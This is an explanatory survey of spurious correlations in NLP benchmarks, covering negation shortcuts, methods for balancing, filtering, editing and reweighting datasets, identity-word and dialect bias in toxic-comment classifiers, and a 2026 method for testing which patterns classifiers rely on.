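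All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact sentences without the clues. They could evidently draw the inferences, but relied on clues when the sentence was damaged. The comparison has weaknesses, since a single volunteer checked most of the pairs and the clue-free hypotheses were longer.

Models can also fail by giving negation too little weight. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or even less so, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the problem in current models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered a question correctly without the negation, it repeated the same answer ("Madrid")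 to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Few people would seriously ask such a question, and a model might reasonably treat "not" as a mistake, so these rates may not apply to ordinary text. But the model repeated its original answer more often when it was more confident of it, which suggests that strong associations between the other words can outweigh the negation. Training a model to be invariant to "not" would make this fault worse. Training on contrasting examples seems more promising. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* reports accuracies above 99% on several test sets for BERT-type models trained directly on two inference datasets about negation, but the test data closely resembled the training examples, so these scores may again reflect patterns peculiar to those datasets.

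## Balancing a dataset word by word: what it removes and what it leaves

If every correlation between a word and a label is spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the dataset by adding, removing or reweighting examples until no word predicts the label. For example, VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images, balances its answers by pairing each question with a second image that has a different answer. Such attempts test Gardner and colleagues' rule in practice, because they can show whether a balanced dataset still contains shortcuts and whether classifiers trained on it stop relying on single words.

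### From single words to pairs

In Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases, no single word predicts the label, but a program can still memorize the pairs. The last column shows its answers:

| Phrase | Use | Correct label | Answer from memorized pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | training | positive | positive |
| very bad | training | negative | negative |
| not good | training | negative | negative |
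| not bad | training | positive | positive |
| not very good | test | negative | positive |
| good | test | positive | a guess |

The program uses only pairs of words, so it gets "not very good" wrong and has no basis for labeling "good". Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that removing all spurious correlations also requires balancing pairs of words and then, for the same reason, longer phrases.

They use the XOR function to show where this leads. XOR takes two digits and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

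| Input | Correct label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the correct labels, neither digit predicts the answer alone, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs requires adding a copy of each input with the opposite label. Every input then has both labels, so a model can't learn the answer from the data.

The result is this drastic because each input has only two digits, so a pair is the whole input. Sentences are usually longer, so balancing pairs of words can leave information to learn from. For example, adding "not very good" to the training phrases would balance the pair "very good" and also show how "not" works. Balancing removes all information only if it extends to sequences as long as the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky also make this point, and leave open whether some intermediate level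 would remove every spurious correlation but still leave enough to learn. Their argument is strong against the hope of removing every shortcut but weaker against balancing single words, which they agree can remove some spurious correlations and help classifiers generalize.

### Whether to remove what is usually true

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a fully balanced dataset is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. When Schwartz and Stanovsky wrote in 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was the current president, Joe Biden, but the answer is Donald Trump if the question is about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet if it is about the first season of *The West Wing*. A reader who learns only that somebody received a gift will assume that the person was pleased. These defaults sometimes fail, but Schwartz and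 Stanovsky consider them essential to understanding language and don't want balancing to keep models from learning them.

One can accept this and still want a balanced test, because a model can learn defaults elsewhere. Language models encounter many of them in pretraining, the initial training on large collections of text. A test can then balance these defaults, as it can balance the word "amazing" in film reviews.

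Brown and colleagues found evidence that models already have such knowledge when they are tested. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-intensive test, without the images. Training a smaller language model on the text of some of the questions hardly changed its score on the rest, so GPT-4o's success probably came from prior knowledge and not from patterns in the test.

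Fine-tuning a model on balanced data might still make it lose useful knowledge. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Ciarán M. and O'Riordan (2026) argue that training should remove the spurious correlation but not the underlying concept, which a pretrained model may need for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, is meant to stop a model from relying more on the concept during fine-tuning while preserving what it learned before. Tests of common sense pose a different problem, because the default is often the correct answer.

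Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest three alternatives to balancing. Researchers could add more examples of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes a word's contribution. They could let models decline to answer or ask for more information. They could also stop training on large labelled datasets and instead give a model a few examples or none, although it may already have learned spurious correlations in pretraining.

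An ambiguous movie review illustrates the case for declining to answer. The writer of "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." could be pleased or disappointed, but RoBERTa, trained on SST-2, labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods of interpreting its answer all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words.

### Filtering out the easy examples

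Researchers can also balance a dataset by adversarial filtering, in which they use a model, rather than word counts, to find examples that are too easy and then remove or replace them. SWAG and its successor HellaSwag test whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a short passage. For both datasets, a language model wrote the wrong endings, and researchers replaced those that a classifier could easily reject.

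The filtered datasets did not stay difficult for long. People score 88% on SWAG. The best models scored below 60% when it was released, but *HellaSwag* (2019) reports that BERT soon reached over 86%. Schwartz and Stanovsky list similar gains, from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun understanding. They describe an arms race in which larger models find subtler correlations and researchers respond with stricter filters. The scores alone don't establish that the gains came from subtler correlations, since better understanding of the passages would also raise them.

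A later audit of HellaSwag, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), gives more direct evidence. It removed the passages or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 chose the right ending for about 84% of the questions with the passage and 62% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. Many questions therefore don't require the passage, although an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignores the passage when it has one, as Srikanth and Rudinger showed for inference.

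The wrong endings explain much of this. Another language model annotated the questions, and Chizhov and colleagues checked a sample of its annotations against human judgements. The model found utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of the questions. One such ending recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Length also matters, since Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% otherwise. An adversarial filter removes only the wrong endings that its own model can detect, so endings that passed the filter in 2019 can be easy for a later model to reject.

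Brown and colleagues compared filtering a test with removing the same number of questions at random. They used handwritten rules, based on how predictable the answers were, to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. A video model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with it, down from 57.1. The advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random removal left it at 12.4. An automated filter that removed the same number of questions raised the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The rules therefore removed some real shortcuts, but they also changed what the test covers, because they deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones.

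Swayamdipta and colleagues filtered SNLI by selecting "ambiguous" pairs, for which a classifier's confidence in the correct label fluctuated during training. They found that a classifier trained only on these pairs generalized better. Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels in this subset and compared it with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words passed the z-test in the ambiguous subset, and the reduction included common words with only a slight skew.

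The two samples were the same size, so the test's sensitivity to size doesn't explain the difference. Gardner and colleagues take the difference as further support for their rule. But ambiguous pairs may also be harder in other ways, which could explain the better generalization. Gardner and colleagues also find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word. Removing every contradiction that contains "nobody", for instance, would remove the word almost entirely from SNLI.

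### Editing texts to change the label

Researchers can also edit existing texts and label the results. Gardner and colleagues define a word's edit sensitivity, s, as the probability that an edit changed the label, given that the edited text contains the word.

Suppose that 80% of the original reviews with the word "plot" are positive and that the editors never touch that word. An edited review with "plot" is positive if it was positive and kept its label, or if it was negative and changed its label:

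p(positive | plot, after editing) = 0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.2 × s

If the edits never change the label, the share stays at 80%. If they change it half the time, the share is 50% and the correlation disappears. If they always change it, the share falls to 20%, and the correlation is as strong as before but in the opposite direction.

Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version, which assumes that the words, the edits and the label changes are all independent of each other. Under these assumptions, the edited texts show no correlation between a word and the label only if the original selection was unbiased, the label changes half the time, or the editing always adds the word where it was missing. The last is impractical because editors would have to do this for every word. They admit that human edits can't meet the assumptions, since people change words because those words affect the label.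 They therefore offer the result as a guideline, and suggest changing about half of the labels and continuing to check for new correlations.

Edited versions of two datasets gave different results. In BoolQ, which pairs passages with yes-or-no questions, words had a median edit sensitivity of 0.43. By the formula above, that would reduce a share of 80% to about 54%. Many words in the original questions had favoured one answer, but almost none passed the z-test after editing. In the IMDB film reviews, the edits always changed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00. The overall pattern of correlations looked the same as before, as one would expect if many of them had reversed.

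Reversed correlations can still be useful if researchers pool the edited reviews with the originals. In this invented example, the editors leave "plot" alone and change every label by swapping "amazing" and "dull":

| Word | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 80 positive, 20 negative | 20 positive, 80 negative | 100 positive, 100 negative |
| amazing | 80 positive, 20 negative | 80 positive, 20 negative | 160 positive, 40 negative |
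| dull | 20 positive, 80 negative | 20 positive, 80 negative | 40 positive, 160 negative |

The 80 negative "dull" reviews become positive "amazing" reviews, and the 20 positive ones become negative. In the pooled data, "plot" occurs equally often with each label, but "amazing" is as informative as before because the word and the label changed together. These data still contain spurious correlations under Gardner and colleagues' rule, but they are close to ideal by Eisenstein's standard, because the edits balanced a word that doesn't affect the sentiment and kept the correlations of two words that do.

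*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* used this approach on SNLI, pooling the original pairs with versions whose premises a language model had rewritten. In the pooled validation set, contradictions fell from 100% to 50% of the pairs whose hypothesis contains "nobody is". A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label at most one of the two correctly when given an original pair and its rewritten version.

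After further training on about 29,000 such pairs, ELECTRA-Small answered both versions correctly in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When the training also included an equal number of ordinary pairs, the gain was the same and ordinary accuracy fell only to 88.4%. The study attributes the larger drop to forgetting. The label mix may also have contributed, since only a sixth of the rewritten set was neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. The improvement may be partly specific to this kind of rewriting, because the same procedure produced the training and validation pairs.

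### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count more than others during training. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested whether this stops classifiers from learning word correlations. Dodge and Smith had also worked on *Competency Problems*, but the new study applied that paper's rule only to inference and to detecting whether two questions mean the same thing, tasks where few people would dispute it.

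They searched for weights that would make the labels equally common among the examples containing each word that occurs at least 100 times. SNLI has 3,866 such words. They then measured how far, on average, a label's share among examples with a given word was from its overall share. They did the same for 200 random word pairs, which the method had not tried to balance. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora.

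| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | not measured | not measured |

Reweighting reduced the imbalance of single words in three datasets but increased it in MNLI, where it was already low. In the three datasets where it fell, word pairs became more skewed.

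To find out what classifiers had learned, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They compared accuracy on test examples that contained one of these words and had its usual label with accuracy on those that had another label, then calculated the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. For RoBERTa trained on the original SNLI, this probability was at most about 10⁻²³. After reweighting, it was still about 10⁻¹⁴. On QQP, it rose from at most about 10⁻¹⁷ to at most about 10⁻⁵. QNLI was the only dataset on which the reweighted models showed no clear gap, and the evidence there was already weak before reweighting.

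The remaining bias could have come from pretraining, so the experiments also included simpler networks trained from scratch. These networks showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets, with or without reweighting.

Balancing is difficult for a word like "nobody", which occurs in 2,368 contradictions in SNLI's training data and only 13 other sentence pairs. To give each of the three labels a third of the weight, the 13 exceptions must together count twice as much as all the contradictions, so each exception counts about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The actual weights differ because the method adjusts thousands of words at once. A classifier can memorize 13 pairs without learning how "nobody" works in general. Any other phrase in those pairs also gains a lot of weight, which may be why word pairs became more skewed. Serrano and colleagues also point to the lack of variety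 among the exceptions, and add that some may be of poor quality.

They conclude that altering existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from models. The experiment supports this for reweighting, but the tiny probabilities don't measure the size of the remaining accuracy gap. Some of the gap could also exist because examples with unusual labels are harder, as Joshi and colleagues found for inference pairs with low word overlap.

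### Generating new examples

New examples can provide the variety that reweighting lacks. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained the language model GPT-2 to generate premises and hypotheses with labels. They discarded examples for which a RoBERTa classifier gave the intended label a low probability. They then built the new dataset in batches, using a z-test filter to reject any example with a feature that already correlated strongly with its label. The features included words, word pairs, length, word overlap and the predictions of a classifier given only the hypothesis.

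GPT-2 had learned SNLI's patterns so well that the filter would have rejected about 85% of its examples. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further to avoid the suspect features. They also filtered the original datasets and combined them with the new examples. BERT-base's accuracy changed as follows:

| Training data | Test | Original data | Filtered and generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary SNLI pairs | 90.5% | 88.1% |
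| SNLI | Hard SNLI pairs | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| MNLI | HANS | 54.4% | 67.7% |

Another version kept all of the original SNLI and added only filtered examples. It raised accuracy on the hard pairs to 81.8% without reducing ordinary accuracy, so a dataset does not have to be fully balanced to help.

Balance is only one source of these gains. The new version of SNLI had about 928,000 pairs instead of 549,000, and the new version of MNLI was nearly twice as large as the original. RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT-base, also helped choose the examples. But RoBERTa had learned from the original data, so it may have rejected some valid examples that broke the old patterns.

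The benefit was smaller for stronger models. RoBERTa-large already scored 75.7% on HANS after training on the original MNLI, and adding filtered examples raised this to 78.7%. Its accuracy on the two hard sets of MNLI rose by only 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points.

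## Identity words in toxic-comment detection: when harm decides

When a classifier relies on "cat" in SNLI, the only harm is a misleading test score. But websites use toxicity classifiers to help decide which comments appear, so a mistake can silence somebody or leave an attack online. Researchers in this field often object to a correlation because relying on it harms a group of people, even if the correlation is real and stable.

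### How "gay" came to signal toxicity

People who attack a religious, ethnic or sexual group usually name it. If a dataset has few harmless comments that name the group, the name will predict abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) found this pattern in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

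"Gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same data, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If that share also holds for the training comments, then

p(toxic | gay) = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation for other words gives:

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of the word's comments that are toxic |
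|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, and "heterosexual" occurs in only about 40 comments.

Every label behind these figures could be correct. The problem, as with "sleeping" in SNLI, is the mix of examples. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Slides published by Data Council list similar cases, including a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today."

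Dixon and colleagues distinguish this fault in the classifier, which they call unintended bias, from the unfairness it may cause. If a site deletes every comment above a certain score, the bias harms people who write about gay topics. If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones as they go, comments with "gay" appear sooner and other people's comments appear later. If the site publishes all the acceptable comments at the same time, the bias may harm no author at all. So the harm depends partly on how the site uses the scores, which nobody can learn from the dataset.

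### Adding harmless sentences

To weaken the correlations, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed identity words. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced each word within each range of lengths.

They tested the result on 77,000 artificial comments, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity words into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". The test comes close to Gardner and colleagues' standard, because the identity word alone shouldn't reveal the label.

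For each word, they compared the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flagged with the share for all words together. The sum of these differences fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the choice of passages mattered. These totals presumably cover all ten training runs, because the differences for 51 words could add up to at most 51 for a single classifier. The average difference would then have fallen from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

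Much of the bias therefore remained. The added passages also came from an encyclopedia, so the classifier may have learned in part that encyclopedic prose is harmless. That would do little to stop it from wrongly flagging a casual comment by a gay user as toxic.

### Dialect and disputed labels

A classifier can also penalize a group when the text doesn't name it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied the dialect African American English (AAE) in two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

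A classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on tweets in white-aligned English (87.5%). But it classified 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive white-aligned ones. Most AAE tweets in this collection had the label "offensive", so errors on the rest hardly affected the accuracy. On a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race, the classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if its author was African American.

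Some of the labels for tweets in African American English (AAE) may be wrong, unlike the labels for "gay". Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered "yes" in 42.5% of their judgements of AAE tweets. The share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's estimated dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race.

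The experiment shows that context changes workers' judgements, but it doesn't show which judgements are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The smaller collection of tweets started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech, so it probably over-represents tweets that use such terms in a friendly way.

Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they note that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms. The dialect estimates are also uncertain. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognizing dialect from written text tricky and contested. Later work, such as *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), estimated dialect with the same program as Sap and colleagues, so any errors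 in it would affect several studies.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Xia, Field and Tsvetkov trained a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from using signs of African American English (AAE). The classifier wrongly flagged far fewer AAE tweets and lost little accuracy. But if the labels are biased, accuracy partly measures agreement with that bias, so a better classifier could score lower.

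### CivilComments-WILDS and worst-group accuracy

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced the dataset behind CivilComments-WILDS, in which crowdworkers annotated the identities that each comment mentions. *WILDS* (2020) included it in a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives the 16 groups used for worst-group accuracy. A classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

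Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, compare 12 training methods, including these six:

| Training method | Comments with known groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Group-DRO (concentrates on the worst-performing group) | Training and validation | 69.0% | 89.9% |
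| LISA (blends pairs of examples) | Training and validation | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| JTT (trains again, stressing earlier mistakes) | Validation | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| POTER (Jo and colleagues' reweighting method) | Validation | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| LEIA (a method from 2026) | Validation | 72.9% | 90.9% |

Ravuru and Srivastava also report worst-group scores of 56% to 59% after ordinary training and about 72% with their best methods. This is a large gain, with little loss of average accuracy. But the best method is only four points ahead of Group-DRO, which dates from 2019, and more than a quarter of the answers in the worst group are still wrong. The score also doesn't show whether the classifier is flagging harmless mentions of a group or missing attacks on it.

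Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports 82.6% for a model behind Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, but it doesn't divide its eight groups by label. Suppose 80 of 100 comments about a religion are harmless, and a classifier is right about 76 of those and 12 of the 20 toxic ones. Its accuracy is 88% if we count the comments as one group, but if we split them by label, accuracy on the worse group is 60%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a still coarser grouping for one experiment, with four groups based on whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

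Worst-group accuracy also depends on correct labels. Jo and colleagues mislabelled some training photographs in a bird-recognition task and found that Group-DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with the original labels to 52.2% when 30% were wrong. A method that gives more weight to examples the classifier gets wrong will also give more weight to mislabelled ones. They then mislabelled only photographs from the small groups that such methods are meant to help. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, a competing method designed for label errors fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3%. They didn't repeat these tests on comments, but biased labels for one dialect would also be errors concentrated in a small group. POTER might not solve that problem, because it needs a validation set with correct labels.

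### When changing the group changes the label

Eisenstein's UIF condition rejects the correlation between "gay" and toxicity. To satisfy it, comments with "gay" would have to be toxic 9.6% of the time, like comments in general. (Gardner and colleagues' original condition, an even split between the labels, suits these data badly, since 58% is closer to one half than 9.6% is.)

Counterfactual invariance leads to the same conclusion for most comments. "My Muslim neighbour repaired my bicycle" is harmless and stays harmless if "Muslim" becomes "Jewish" or "tall", so a classifier whose answer changes has made a mistake.

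In one of Dixon and colleagues' toxic templates, however, changing one word changes the label. "Muslim people are gross and universally terrible" could easily drive a reader out of a discussion, but "Morning people are gross and universally terrible" is a joke about early risers. The labels differ because the first sentence attacks people for their religion, and many definitions of hate speech require an attack on a protected group. A classifier that ignored the word would have to give both sentences the same label.

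In such comments, identity words resemble "not" in inference. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the identity word's probability of necessity is zero in the sentence about the bicycle but high in the insult. Its probability of sufficiency is low, since adding "Muslim" to a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic. A classifier should therefore be able to use the word together with the rest of the comment.

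A weaker requirement is that the answer stay the same when one protected group replaces another. This works for "Muslim" and "Jewish" in both examples, but not for every word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites two sentences from HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detectors. "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful, while "We fought hard for queer rights" is not. Replacing "queer" with "Catholic" in the first sentence would change the group but also remove a possible slur.

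Dixon and colleagues' measure avoids this difficulty by comparing error rates across identity words, separately for harmless and toxic comments. A perfect classifier would pass even if 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic.

Existing systems often fail to distinguish harmful uses of such words from harmless ones. The four models in the original 2021 HateCheck study correctly recognized only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless profanity almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, some newer and some older, in 11 languages. Two were current guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages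 but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

Two of the paper's three authors work for the company Tuteliq. The tests don't establish the paper's larger claim that a system based on what messages do would treat languages more equally. They do give a good reason to measure both kinds of error, because a system that flags nothing in some language never silences its speakers but also doesn't protect them.

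### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

To find out why researchers reject correlations, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar for papers with the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", at least one citation and a freely available PDF. They found 713 papers, screened a random 200, kept 49 and added 16 from bibliographies. Both coded these 65 papers and agreed on four "frames", or grounds for objecting. They then applied the frames to the remaining 513, of which 222 were relevant, bringing the total to 287.

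Generalizability appeared in 44% of the papers, relevance in 36%, harmfulness in 28% and human-likeness in 18%, with some papers falling under more than one. The search may have understated the share for harmfulness, because work on toxic comments often uses other terms. Dixon and colleagues, for instance, write about "unintended bias" and never call a correlation spurious.

A correlation can pass under one frame and fail under another. The entries below take some judgement:

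| Correlation | Generalizes? | Relevant? | Human-like? | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gay" with toxicity | Yes, wherever the group attracts much abuse | Sometimes, as part of an attack | No, if readers judge whole comments | No |
| AAE with "offensive" | Yes, on tweets that similar workers label | No | Yes, if the humans are those workers | No |
| "Cat" with contradiction | No | No | No | Yes |

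Bell and Wang discuss the first row's case. They consider it a true and stable fact that many minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, but a model that relies on this fact will penalize innocent mentions of those groups. The second row is more troubling for anyone who wants a model to imitate people, because a classifier that closely matches its annotators could also reproduce their misreading of a dialect.

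### The exception for social bias

Schwartz and Stanovsky defend defaults that are usually true, such as the assumption that people enjoy presents, but they suggest an exception for social biases. Text often links professions to a gender or race, and they want to discourage models from relying on such links. They do not object to balancing in these cases, although they still doubt that it can remove every unwanted correlation.

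The exception is sensible, but it makes harm part of the standard. That most nurses are women is as much a fact about the world as that people enjoy presents, but a model may do harm by assuming that a particular nurse is a woman. Schwartz and Stanovsky refer to protected groups but offer no other rule for deciding where harm should count. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers often treat this correlation as spurious because it involves gender, but Bell and Wang doubt that it causes much stereotyping harm.

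If a site deleted 1,000 comments containing the word "gay" from a collection like Dixon and colleagues', it would remove about 580 toxic comments and 420 harmless ones. Guessing "toxic" would be right more often than wrong, so a classifier that could see only this word would gain accuracy by relying on it. Whether removing the 580 toxic comments justifies removing the 420 harmless ones is a question about values.

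### Whose knowledge counts

Eisenstein's position requires knowledge of the task, but people know different things about toxic comments and may disagree.

Annotators' views affect the labels they give. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), which had 173 people rate about 600 posts in one of its studies, recommends interpreting ratings in light of who gave them. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary of this work, annotators whose answers indicated more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English (AAE). A majority vote could hide this disagreement, and recruiting more annotators from the same population wouldn't remove it.

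Members of the affected groups can often judge better than outsiders what a phrase means. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The service mistook playful insults among friends for hostility. Sabadin and colleagues also cite AfriHate, a set of hate-speech datasets in 15 African languages, whose annotators were native speakers familiar with the regional culture. But people within a group can disagree about a reclaimed slur, so consulting them doesn't always produce a single correct label.

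Moderators know how their site uses the scores, and that use determines whom a mistake harms. Developers choose what to measure. Dixon and colleagues picked their 51 identity words by hand and call this only a first step. A group missing from such a list could suffer the same bias unnoticed. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to let parties with differing interests, including developers and users, define the tests that a model must pass. That seems better than leaving the choice to developers alone, but the parties would still have to agree on how many harmless comments a site may remove to stop an attack.

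## Testing which correlated patterns a classifier uses: an experiment of 2026

A classifier can train on data in which "gay" or "never" predicts the label and still not rely on either word. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine the classifier as well as the data. In an August 2026 preprint, Ravuru and Srivastava describe UNMASK, a method that does both with almost no human work. It first looks for correlations, as Gardner and colleagues would, and then edits texts without changing their labels, which resembles Eisenstein's test of counterfactual invariance.

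Earlier methods relied more on human labelling or extra data. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) used words that people had already sorted to train a program to separate spurious words, such as "Spielberg" in film reviews, from genuine ones. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues picked out the words that most affected a model's decisions and compared its predictions across several datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this works only if at least one dataset lacks the pattern, which is unlikely when the same annotation procedure produced them all.

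### From a proposed pattern to an edited text

The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns that recur in them but are not essential to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of computer code that is either true or false of any text, such as a check for 21 negation words in the hypothesis.
2. A program runs each check on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the sample. It merges near-duplicates and selects the ten best.
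3. The researchers look at examples where a pattern points to the wrong label. They keep the pattern if the classifier chooses that wrong label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without knowing what it should be.
5. The classifier reads both versions. It counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

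Step 2 measures correlation with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the six restaurant reviews, the odds of "positive" are 2 to 1 with "amazing" and 1 to 2 without it, so the odds ratio is 4.

### Ten patterns in MNLI

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and the program selected ten. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs. These seven show the range:

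| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT (percentage points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The sentences share more than half their words | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis has a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
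| The premise has "there", "was", "is" or "are", and the hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Both sentences have a word such as "all" or "never", but only one has a negative word | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| The premise has "always", "all" or "every", and the hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

(The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" alone, but in the detailed results it belongs to the whole list of negation words.)

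Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a classifier may ignore a strong correlation. The general point is sound, but this row is a poor example because the result is inconclusive. The published percentages imply that the odds ratio of 10.01 is based on about six sentence pairs, five of them contradictions. The test of BERT used 27 edited pairs and, by the paper's estimate, had a 0.34 chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. BERT's average shift was nearly as large as its shift for negation words, which were tested with 421 pairs. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough for the pattern to pass the test.

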